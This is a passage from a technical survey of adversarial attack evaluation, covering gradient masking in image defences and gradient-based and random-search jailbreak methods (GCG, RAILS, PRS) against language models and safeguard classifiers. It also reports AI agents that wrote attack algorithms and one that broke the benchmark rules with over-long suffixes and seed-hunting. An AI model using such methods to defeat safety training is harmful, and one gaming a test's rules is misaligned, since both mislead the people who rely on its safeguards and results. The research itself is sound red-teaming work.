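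They then gave the single-step attack a random start. It changed each pixel by half the allowed amount in a random direction, computed the gradient at the new point, and used the other half to follow that gradient. The error rate rose to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than following the gradient at the original image. That gradient was larger on average than in an undefended classifier of the same design (0.17 against 0.10), but the loss curved so sharply around each training image that the slope there was a poor guide to the loss further away.

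The group that trained this model already knew that white-box attacks with many steps succeeded against it. Because those stronger attacks transferred poorly, the group wrongly inferred that outsiders could not break the model.

However, surviving transferred attacks is weak evidence of robustness. The winner of a 2017 competition on adversarial defences used a network to remove noise from images before classification. It averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the submitted attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues report that some attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy for this defence on ImageNet under a transferred attack, and 0% when they ran PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together.

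### Estimating the slope from outputs

For defences that block back-propagation, Uesato and colleagues turned to an older method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. It is the finite difference from the rounding example, extended to thousands of pixels:

1. For every pixel, choose at random whether to raise or lower it by a small amount δ.
2. Run the model on the image with these changes added, and again with them subtracted.
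3. Divide the difference in loss by 2δ. This gives an estimate of the slope for each raised pixel and, with the sign reversed, for each lowered one.
4. Average the estimates over many random choices, move the image accordingly, and project it back into the allowed set.

One pair of runs can't separate the effects of 3,072 pixels, but over enough random choices, each pixel's effect can be estimated because the effects of the others roughly cancel. The method needs only output scores, and because δ has a definite size, it can measure the overall slope of the loss despite small steps.

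One of the defences they attacked saves each image as a JPEG file before classifying it. PGD can't differentiate through the rounding in JPEG compression, and earlier tests had used transferred attacks. When each pixel could change by up to 2 out of 255, accuracy on ImageNet was 15% under a transferred attack and 0% under SPSA. SPSA also caused the drop in PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to about 10%.

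But Uesato and colleagues describe gradient-free optimisers like SPSA as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones. PixelDefend is also slow to run, and they say a longer search might have found even more failures in it.

### Logit pairing: a roughened surface

SPSA still follows an estimated slope, so it can get stuck on low peaks, as PGD can. A defence called logit pairing shows how much this can matter. Logits are the scores a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained classifiers to give similar logits to an image and its attacked version, and reported that accuracy on ImageNet under PGD rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two variants that take less computation and need no attacked images: clean logit pairing, which pulls together the logits of pairs of ordinary images,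 and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) retrained the variants that take less compute to train on handwritten digits. They then attacked 1,000 images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 30% of its range. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent, with an adversarially trained model for comparison.

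| | PGD, default settings | PGD, larger steps, 200 iterations | The same, 10,000 restarts | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 | 44.8 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 | 54.1 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 92.9 |

SPSA uncovered only part of the problem, and a better-tuned gradient attack with a great many restarts exposed the rest. Plots of the loss show that the surface around some images has so many local maxima that only a few starting points lead to a failure. This resembles the rotation problem in that the slopes are correct, but here the training method created the local maxima. Mosbach and colleagues class it as a particular case of masked gradients.

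They were less dismissive of the full method, which pairs images with attacked versions. It kept 88.9% accuracy on digits under their strongest attack, but they could not tell whether its small advantage over adversarial training was real or came from further distortion of the loss surface. On Tiny ImageNet, a model released by Kannan and colleagues kept 31.8% accuracy under a single 10-step PGD run, but only 3.6% under PGD with larger steps, 400 iterations and 100 restarts.

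### Square Attack

Ten thousand restarts of 200 steps amount to two million gradient steps for every image that survives. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) exposes these models with much less computation, and without computing or estimating a gradient. When each pixel can change by at most ε, the attack works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raised or lowered by the full ε at random.
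2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the change across the whole square to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Run the model. If the right category's lead over its nearest rival has shrunk, keep the new square. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model fails or the budget runs out.

On a picture 224 pixels wide, Square Attack's default settings start with squares about 50 pixels wide and end with squares 3 pixels wide. The shape matters because the target networks first combine neighbouring pixels through small square filters, and a uniform patch can shift the output of many filters at once. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, Square Attack needed an average of 73 runs of the model per image, compared with 339 when the same number of changed pixels were scattered at random.

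Square Attack can jump over small peaks and flat areas that would stop PGD, because each trial moves a patch from one end of its permitted range to the other. On the digit models of Mosbach and colleagues, one run of at most 20,000 evaluations left 6.1% accuracy for clean logit pairing and 2.6% for logit squeezing, about as good as 10,000 restarts of PGD. SPSA, another black-box attack, did far worse despite using at least 1.6 million evaluations on each surviving image, so black-box attacks do not always search well. On the CIFAR-10 version of logit squeezing, PGD with 100 restarts was the stronger attack, leaving 1.7% accuracy compared with 7.2% for Square Attack.

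### Why AutoAttack includes both kinds of search

AutoAttack combines Square Attack with three gradient attacks because the four attacks fail for different reasons. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Square Attack did better than the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models in Croce and Hein's evaluation. Its advantage was 2 points on the adversarially trained digit model described earlier, and 12 points on the CIFAR-10 defence that AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%.

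Other corrections came from improving the gradient attacks. Croce and Hein trace one failure of PGD to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a classifier gives a picture the scores 400 for cat, 200 for dog and 0 for fox. The probability of "dog" is about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The probability of "cat" is stored as exactly 1, and the computed gradient of the loss is zero. Dividing all the scores by 100 gives 4, 2 and 0, with probabilities of roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The classifier's decisions stay the same, but the gradient is no longer zero, so PGD can use it. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, almost every entry of the gradient was zero until Croce and Hein rescaled the scores, after which PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

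AutoAttack avoids the problem with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct category, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Both sets of scores in the example give −0.5, and the loss becomes positive only when the classifier is wrong. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy under AutoAttack's improved PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with the new loss. Both attacks used the same gradient-based search.

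The arithmetic problem still occurs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found zero gradients in ballot classifiers that were so confident their probabilities came out as exactly 1 and 0. The original ratio needs at least three categories, so the paper used a modified version, which made the attack work again.

### The case for repairing the gradient

These results suggest that the problem is often the gradient the tester supplies, and that gradient search works well with a repaired one. On PixelDefend, SPSA reduced accuracy to 10% and the stand-in gradient reduced it to 9%, in separate implementations. Averaged gradients were enough to break random resizing, and ordinary PGD broke the denoiser once Uesato and colleagues ran the attack through the whole system. Against thermometer encoding, a transferred attack revealed a problem by lowering accuracy from 80% to 67%, but reaching 30% required a repaired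 gradient.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) provide the broadest support for this view in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They took thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although the designers had already tested nearly all of them with attacks meant to be adaptive. Each new attack was simpler than the designers' own and as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to maximise a loss that did not track the attack's success, so even a perfect optimiser could have missed the failures.

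Their study also partly supports the other side. For five of the thirteen defences, the lessons they list include changing the optimiser or its settings. They also found that black-box attacks sometimes do better on losses that are difficult to differentiate. One of the five defences, k-winners-take-all, is designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a small change in the input can switch many units on or off and make the prediction jump.

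In practice, a tester also has to know that a gradient is broken before repairing it. This is harder when masking arises in training, because there is no obvious component to replace, as there is with thermometer encoding. For example, *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tested several training methods that give extra weight to important images. These methods tended not to improve robustness against SPSA, which suggests that their gains under gradient attacks came from masking. A black-box search is useful here even when it is weaker than the best gradient attack, because any image that only the black-box search can break is a failure that the gradient attack missed.

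Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs without any tuning, but this is compatible with that conclusion because they present it as a minimum test for new defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Liu and colleagues used for their own tests, lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

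### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Like PixelDefend, many recent image defences purify the input with a generative model, often a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, Kassis and colleagues showed that attacks on these defences had been using incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps, and released DiffBreak, a tool that computes them correctly. The review adds that no unified procedure yet handles masking across deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

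A re-evaluation can also find little sign of masking in a defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image with a neural network before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, lost most of its apparent robustness under adaptive attacks, a classic case of masking. Models that reconstruct more realistic images lost only a little. Against a realistic model called CRDR, PGD with the true gradients was the strongest attack or close to it, as expected if nothing were masked. But when each pixel could change by up to 16 out of 255, a stand-in gradient from a second network sometimes produced a stronger attack than the true one. The suggested explanation is that such large changes take the images outside the range the compression model handles well, where its gradients are less useful.

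The same error also appears in privacy research. Model inversion attacks use a model's gradients to reconstruct images from its training data, and some defences work by changing those gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers had been testing defences with fixed attacks and settings. Some defences had seemed to escape a known trade-off between privacy and adversarial robustness, but they fitted it much better once the attacks were adapted to each defence.

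### Are gradients enough for small pixel changes?

Mądry and colleagues limited their conjecture about PGD to attacks that use gradients. A stronger claim is that, for small pixel changes, PGD is close to the best attack of any kind on their adversarially trained networks. Uesato and colleagues tested this claim by running SPSA on such a network for CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed in only 0.2% of cases. They call this evidence far from conclusive because SPSA might miss the same failures as PGD.

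Square Attack, a random search, is a better check because it works so differently. On the digit model of Mądry and colleagues, 50 runs left 88.25% accuracy, almost the same as the 88.13% left by the best white-box attack at the time. On a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, it left 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack. Many researchers had tried to lower the accuracy of these two models, mostly with white-box attacks and no limit on computing power, and Square Attack changed the result by less than a point.

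But the agreement does not hold when the allowed set changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the same kind of digit model under a limit on the total change to the image (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) instead of a limit on each pixel. With a limit of 2.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, PGD reduced accuracy to 69.2% with one start and 36.0% with 100. A single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. Two other black-box attacks were weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 75.8% and 94.9%.

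So the claim is reasonable for networks trained with PGD and attacked within the set they were trained on, at least with a well-chosen loss. It doesn't carry over to the same networks attacked under a different limit. For images, some algorithm is usually still the best attacker. Nasr and colleagues, who found people highly effective against language-model defences, write that simple algorithms such as PGD break image defences far more reliably than any human could.

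## Discrete text: why token gradients are a poor guide

On image models, a tester who repairs a masked gradient can usually go back to PGD. A language model's gradients mostly need no repair, but they are harder to use because words cannot change by small amounts. The attacker has to replace one word with another, and the resulting loss may be very different from an estimate based on the gradient at the original word.

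### Predicting the effect of a swap

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2, an open model that many of these studies attack, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model's first layer uses a table to replace each token with an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Everything after that is ordinary arithmetic, so back-propagation can compute the slope of the loss with respect to an embedding, as it does for pixels.

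A typical attack adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to a request. The loss is the negative log probability that the model replies with a chosen target text, usually the start of an answer that agrees to the request. The attacker tries to lower this loss, whereas someone attacking an image classifier tries to raise the classifier's loss.

To guess what a new token would do, most gradient attacks on text use a first-order estimate:

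$$L(\text{new}) \approx L(\text{old}) + (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla L.$$

Here $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the two embeddings and ∇L is the gradient at the old one. The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings. It is attractive because one backward pass gives estimates for all 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single-token swaps in a 20-token suffix on Llama-2.

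The estimate can be badly wrong when the new token's embedding is far from the current one. Suppose each embedding is a single number and the loss is L(x) = (x − 1)². The current token's embedding is 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2.

| Candidate token | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| at x = 1 | 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1 | 0 |
| at x = 4 | 1 + 4 × (−2) = −7 | 9 |

The token at 4 gets the better estimate, but choosing it would raise the loss from 1 to 9, while the token at 1 would lower it to 0. PGD would avoid this mistake by taking a short step and recomputing the slope, but an attacker who swaps tokens cannot take a partial step.

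The estimate also favours distant tokens that lie away from the gradient's direction. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the dot product, which combines how closely a swap follows the gradient with how far it moves the embedding. Suppose the loss falls fastest in the direction (1, 0). A swap that moves the embedding by (2, 0) follows that direction exactly and scores 2. A swap that moves it by (3, 4) is 53 degrees off course but scores 3 because it is longer.

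Xu and colleagues first keep the tokens whose direction fits best and only then favour larger steps. In their ablation, this rule raised the attack success rate from 55% to 65%. Replacing the gradient ranking's greedy choice with random sampling, without the direction rule, left it at 55%. But the rule does not prevent overshooting. In the one-dimensional example, both tokens lie in exactly the right direction, so the one at 4 would still rank higher.

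### From text classifiers to chatbots

The estimate is older than chatbots. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) credits it to Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose HotFlip attack used it to alter the input of text classifiers. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) credits the next step to Wallace and colleagues, who in 2019 used gradient-guided token search to build universal triggers, short strings that cause errors on many inputs.

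Other early attacks on classifiers used no gradients. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), used a genetic algorithm to replace words with near-synonyms. Restricting replacements to near-synonyms can make the set of allowed inputs small enough to check completely. If a sentence has 20 words with 8 synonyms each and the attacker may change at most two words, there are 12,321 versions, and a tester can run them all. If the attacker may change every word, there are about $10^{19}$, which is too many to run, so the tester needs a proof that covers them all. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues gave one kind of proof in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), by computing an upper bound on the loss over all combinations at once.

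Attacks on chatbots usually have no such rules. A suffix of 20 arbitrary Llama-2 tokens can take about $10^{90}$ forms. Some researchers reported in 2023 that they could not produce reliable attacks by searching this space automatically. A better search later that year showed that the models were vulnerable to such attacks.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

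1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient at every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates. With 20 positions, this gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 altered suffixes and compute its true loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start the next round from there.

GCG uses the gradient only to make the shortlist, then uses forward passes to choose the winner. If both tokens from the example above made the shortlist, step 4 would measure their losses as 0 and 9, and GCG would pick the right one. GCG fails when a good token's estimate is so poor that the token never reaches step 4.

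GCG is partly a combinatorial search, and most of its computation goes into the forward passes. A run of 500 rounds tests 256,000 suffixes, fewer than the 640,000 needed to try every single-token swap once.

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three earlier methods on the task of making a model output a given harmful string word for word. All four attacks could change 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps. The table gives each attack's success rate on 100 strings.

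| | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 |
| GCG | 88 | 57 |

GCG is nearly identical to AutoPrompt. Both use the same gradient estimate and the same number of forward passes, but AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tries swaps only there, while GCG spreads its trials over the whole suffix. This change raised success on Vicuna from 25% to 88%. A tester who had used AutoPrompt on Llama-2 would have concluded that the model almost never produces these strings.

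The gap was much smaller on an easier task, where any real attempt to comply with a harmful request counted as a success. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt succeeded 95% of the time and GCG 99%; on Llama-2, the rates were 45% and 56%. A weak search that does well when many suffixes work may still fail almost every time when few do.

GCG moves from one suffix to a neighbouring one, so it can also get stuck, and its success depends heavily on where it starts. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2, a later variant called I-GCG succeeded on every test request when each run began from a suffix optimised on an easier request. With a fixed starting suffix, its success rate was 68%, even with up to 1,000 iterations allowed. *Breadth Beats Depth* addresses this problem by running many short searches and choosing which to continue, instead of extending a single long one.

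### What rounding loses

GBDA and PEZ, the two attacks that never succeeded on the strict task, instead search over a continuous space, where gradient descent can take small steps. They then convert the result back into tokens.

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes a recent method of this kind, Soft-GCG. At each position, it keeps one number for every token in the vocabulary and turns them into probabilities. The model receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, instead of a single token's embedding. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers. By the end, nearly all the weight at each position should be on one token, so that replacing the average with that token's embedding changes little.

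If the weight remains spread over several tokens, rounding can undo the attack. Suppose the loss is again (x − 1)², but the vocabulary has only two tokens, at 0 and 4. A blend of 75% of the first and 25% of the second sits at 1, where the loss is 0. Rounding to the heavier token raises the loss to 1, and rounding to the other raises it to 9. The problem is worse in a 20-token suffix, because gradient descent has tuned each blend to work with the other 19, and rounding replaces all of them.

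On the strict task, the average loss on Vicuna was 2.9 after GBDA, 2.3 after PEZ and 0.1 after GCG. On Llama-2, it was 5.0, 4.5 and 0.3. Zou and colleagues ran GBDA and PEZ from 16 random starts for each string and kept the best, so one unlucky start does not explain their higher losses.

A continuous attacker also has more power than one limited to text. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) compared attacks on a model's internal activations with attacks on its input tokens. The token attack tried the entire vocabulary at each position in turn and used no gradient. Each attack token controlled much less than one token of output, a limit that did not apply to activation attacks. Because the search chose tokens one position at a time, it may have missed better combinations, but the result suggests that text attacks cannot achieve much of what continuous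 attacks can.

Every token sequence is also a blend, so the best blend is at least as good for the attacker as the best token sequence. But if users can send only text, a blend that works as an attack and stops working when rounded to real tokens doesn't count as a model failure, because no user could send it.

### How good is the shortlist?

Cardoso and colleagues tested the swap estimate directly, on a task unrelated to jailbreaks. They searched for prompts that strongly activate a particular direction inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as interpretability researchers do to learn what a direction represents. This is the same kind of search as a jailbreak attack, except that the objective is an activation to maximise instead of a loss.

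One experiment took prompts from earlier GCG runs and generated 64 new swaps for each from the gradient estimate's top 1,024 tokens. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly through the ranking, whereas an accurate estimate would have put most of them near the top. A token ranked 900th was nearly as likely to improve the prompt as one ranked 10th, although the largest improvements clustered near the top.

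This result is weaker evidence against the estimate than it appears, because 1,024 tokens are only about 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements had good ranks. The estimate therefore helps somewhat in choosing which part of the vocabulary to search, but does little to order the tokens within the shortlist.

The gradient estimate also misses some helpful swaps. A further 64 swaps came from the model's predictions of which token was likely at that position, not from the gradient. Many of these helped even though the estimate ranked them poorly. The helpful tokens at the very bottom of the ranking were mostly punctuation and formatting marks, which GCG would never have tried.

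One way to improve the estimate is to average the gradient over several versions of the text with random tokens swapped in. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) does this in its attack on embedding-based search engines, and in an ablation it was one of the attack's most important components. Averaged gradients also broke randomised image defences, but here the model is not random, and the averaging smooths out a slope that is valid only very close to one token. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) instead uses the gradient to choose which positions to change. It reports that GCG's best suffixes usually came from replacing tokens whose own gradient value was positive.

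Other evidence suggests that GCG doesn't need a very accurate gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni et al., 2026) skipped the backward pass and used a simple linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal state. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, GCG succeeded about as often with predicted gradients as with exact ones (50.9% vs. 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B, and 19.4% vs. 17.2% on Llama-2-7B).

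Predicted gradients worked badly for PGD on continuous embeddings. On Qwen2.5-3B, ten steps of PGD succeeded on 72.1% of requests with exact gradients and 18.7% with predicted ones. PGD takes each gradient step without checking whether it helps, so errors build up. GCG checks every candidate with a forward pass before accepting it, which probably explains why it can work with less accurate gradients.

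A cleaner test would keep the rest of GCG unchanged and fill the shortlist with random tokens. Ciosek and colleagues ran a random baseline, which reached 5.9% on Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% on Llama-2-7B. It generated one random suffix for each request and did no searching, so, as they point out, it is a different test. The low scores show that searching matters, but not how much of the benefit comes from the gradient.

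### Random search at the same budget

The gradient-free attack RAILS comes close to the missing test because its most basic form is roughly GCG with a random shortlist. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, designed it for an attacker who can see output scores but not weights. In each round, it makes 1,024 random token swaps, computes the loss for each and continues from the best.

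Nurlanov and colleagues ran the basic version of random search and GCG on Llama-2-7B, each with 250,000 evaluations and a 20-token suffix. Random search succeeded on 42% of requests (plus or minus 4 points) and GCG on 45% (plus or minus 5), so the gradient made no clear difference on this task.

That is less surprising than it sounds, because random selection is already quite a strong baseline to compare the gradient against. On average, the best of 1,024 random swaps is better than 99.9% of all the swaps available.

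RAILS also has a much higher headline figure on Llama-2, 90.2% against 43.9% for GCG, but the two aren't directly comparable because the GCG figure comes from other papers and RAILS could try up to 20 prompts per request. In the equal-budget experiments, the full version of RAILS reached 80%, and most of the improvement over 42% came from how it chose among the suffixes it had already found. It saved suffixes throughout the search and used a classifier to check which ones produced harmful replies, a procedure GCG could also use.

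Dropping the gradient also makes it easier to optimise a suffix against several models at once. Different models split text into different tokens, which makes their gradients hard to combine, but random search only requires each model's loss on the same text. RAILS could therefore optimise suffixes against several open models together. Those suffixes then succeeded on 51.2% of requests to Gemini Pro 1.5, an older closed model from Google, compared with 12.5% for GCG.

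*Claudini* (2026) reaches a very different conclusion about random search. In its test, an attack must make a model output ten random tokens using a 15-token input. All methods get the same amount of computation, and any backward passes count toward it. The table gives the average loss over five models, where lower is better for the attacker.

| Attack | Type of search | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
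| TAO-Attack, token selection only | gradient shortlist | 3.26 |
| GCG | gradient shortlist | 4.43 |
| PGD on blended tokens | continuous | 4.44 |
| GBDA | continuous | 11.01 |
| PEZ | continuous | 11.21 |
| PRS, without its template | random | 12.33 |
| RAILS | random | 13.01 |

The random searches barely got started. A model that gave all 32,000 Llama-2 tokens equal probability would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4 per token. On Llama-2, RAILS ended at 11.11 and GCG at 4.15. (This assumes that the reported losses are averages per token, as their size suggests.)

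A difference in compute budget is unlikely to explain the conflict with Nurlanov and colleagues' result. *Claudini* allows up to roughly 300,000 forward passes on a 7-billion-parameter model, similar to their 250,000. The conflict may arise partly because RAILS concentrates on getting the first tokens of the target right, so an average over all ten could understate its progress. But the version of PRS tested here does not concentrate on the first tokens, and it did almost as badly.

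Task difficulty is the more likely reason. Many suffixes can make a chatbot begin its reply agreeably, and random swaps find some of them, but very few inputs make a model output ten unrelated tokens in the right order. Random swaps therefore rarely make progress on the stricter task, and even a noisy gradient becomes useful. AutoPrompt and GCG also had similar results on the easy task and a wide gap on the strict one. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation by running random and gradient-based search on targets of gradually increasing difficulty.

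PRS owes its success in jailbreaking to a hand-written template as well as to search. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) introduced the method, which randomly changes a suffix and keeps the changes that help. The suffix sits inside a long template adapted to the model. Nurlanov and colleagues list success rates for PRS of 82% on Llama-2 and 95% on Llama-3, compared with 43.9% and 9% for GCG.

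Much of the success in those figures seems to have come from the human-designed parts of the attack, so they are weak evidence that random search beats gradients. *Claudini* removed the template, the specially chosen starting suffixes and the judge used to decide when to stop, and the remaining search performed poorly. The task changed at the same time, so this result doesn't measure how much the human contribution mattered. Measuring that would require running the template without the search, and the search without the template, on the same requests.

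### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

*Claudini* mainly tested whether AI agents could invent better attacks. The agents received the code and results of 33 existing attack algorithms, wrote new algorithms rather than suffixes, tested them under a fixed computing budget, and repeated the cycle without human help. Most experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a harmful request as safe. On 40 requests that the agents had not seen, the best existing algorithm, I-GCG, succeeded 47.5% of the time. Two independent runs of the agents produced algorithms that succeeded 75% and 80% of the time.

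The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it processes. The best earlier algorithm succeeded in 82% of cases, even with automatically tuned settings. The best new algorithms succeeded in all 50 cases. The agents had developed these algorithms on different, smaller models and on random targets, so the algorithms were not tailored to this defence.

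The new algorithms still depend on gradients and need full access to the model's weights. The earlier results of 47.5% and 82% were therefore due to weaknesses in the older algorithms, not to a limit on what gradient-based search can find.

Some of those weaknesses were in the settings. Tuning them, with no other change, lowered GCG's average loss on random targets from 4.43 to 3.26, which matched untuned TAO-Attack, a method that redesigns token selection. Some published refinements did worse than the original GCG. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) argues that GCG relies too heavily on local gradient information, and its version adds random sampling to GCG's choices. That version had a loss of 9.95 in *Claudini*'s test.

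The agents' most successful algorithm for random targets is continuous. It builds on a method called ADC, which starts from blends of tokens and gradually forces each position towards a single token, so the final rounding does little damage. On Qwen-2.5-7B it reached a loss of 0.26, compared with 2.45 for the best tuned version of a strong existing attack, I-GCG with rescaled gradients. A well-designed search can evidently reduce the damage from rounding, even though GBDA and PEZ failed.

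On the safeguard model, the older algorithms had a different weakness. I-GCG did well on the single request used for development, but its success did not carry over to unseen requests. It brought the loss on the development request down to 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the best new algorithm. On the unseen requests, its loss was 0.91, compared with 0.23 for the new algorithm.

The agents mostly combined parts of published attacks and adjusted the settings, and they did much worse without the library of earlier methods. Their main original contributions were ways to escape local minima, such as randomly replacing some tokens when a run stops improving. The agents also sometimes cheated. In one run, Claude started using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds, which lowered the loss in development but did not help on unseen targets.

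OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found that, because the input was longer than the target, an attack could start with the target already copied into the input. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this shortcut gave a loss of 0.04, compared with 7.62 for GCG. The main comparison excludes it because it is not a better way to search, but it proves that inputs with almost no loss existed and that ordinary searches such as GCG had not come close to that loss.

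The agents' algorithms also miss stronger attacks on some models. On Llama-2, the algorithm that did best on Qwen had a loss of 4.49, worse than plain GCG at 4.15 and much worse than tuned GCG at 3.05. On Gemma-2-2B, it reached 1.41, while the original, untuned ADC reached 0.27. A tester who ran only the algorithm with the best average would have underestimated the worst case on both models.

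## Testing an attack on problems with a known answer

When an attack search finds no failures, either the model is robust or the search is too weak. Testers could have mistaken AutoPrompt's low score on Llama-2 for evidence of robustness until GCG found many of the failures AutoPrompt had missed. But testers usually can't wait for someone to invent a better search.

In a known-answer test, the tester runs the search on a problem that is known to contain a failure. If the search finds nothing, it has missed that failure. Programmers test a sorting routine in the same way, on a list whose correct order they already know.

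Problems with a known answer are hard to get because nobody knows the worst case for most models. Researchers have obtained them by computing exact answers for small networks, finding rare failures by brute force, and planting failures in models.

### Turning a network into a mixed-integer program

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) computed the exact robust accuracy of several handwritten-digit classifiers. They rewrote each network as a mixed-integer program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Good software exists for solving such programs.

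The ReLUs are the only parts of these networks that aren't already linear. Suppose a ReLU receives x and outputs y = max(x, 0), and the tester has worked out that x stays between l and u for every image in the allowed set. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0. If l is at least 0, the output is always x. In the remaining case, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off, and impose

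$$y \ge x, \quad y \ge 0, \quad y \le x - l(1-a), \quad y \le u\,a, \quad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

With l = −2 and u = 3, the fourth condition becomes y ≤ 0 if a = 0, so y must be 0. If a = 1, the third becomes y ≤ x, so y must equal x. The constraints therefore allow exactly the values that the ReLU can produce.

The tester then adds the limits on each pixel and the condition that some wrong category outscores the right one. Any solution is an image the model misclassifies, and proving that no solution exists proves that the model is robust within those limits.

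With n undecided ReLUs there are $2^n$ patterns of on and off, so the solver needs to skip most of them. It first lets every variable a take fractional values, which gives a linear program that is quick to solve. Every real failing image also satisfies this looser program, so if the program has no solution, the solver can discard all the patterns at once. Otherwise it fixes one of the variables at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the procedure on each half.

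The time per image depends heavily on how many ReLUs are undecided. One of the digit classifiers has 4,804 ReLUs, of which 121 were undecided for the average image, and each image took about 3.5 seconds. A second network with the same design, but trained against PGD, had 546 undecided ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image.

### What PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues obtained a definite answer on every test image for five digit classifiers. The table compares the exact error rates with those under PGD, in percent. The limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column, calculated from the others, covers images that the classifier gets right without an attack but gets wrong in at least one allowed version.

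| Network and limit | Error, no attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Breakable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 11 |
| Fully connected, 0.1 | 4.02 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 12 |
| Convolutional, 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 18 |
| Convolutional, 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 21 |
| Convolutional, 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 43 |

The gaps in error are far smaller than the 60 points that PGD missed on rotations, which fits the earlier evidence that PGD is a good attack on small pixel changes. But PGD missed at least 10% of the breakable images on each network, and over 40% at the widest limit. It was especially likely to miss images whose nearest failure was close to the edge of the allowed set.

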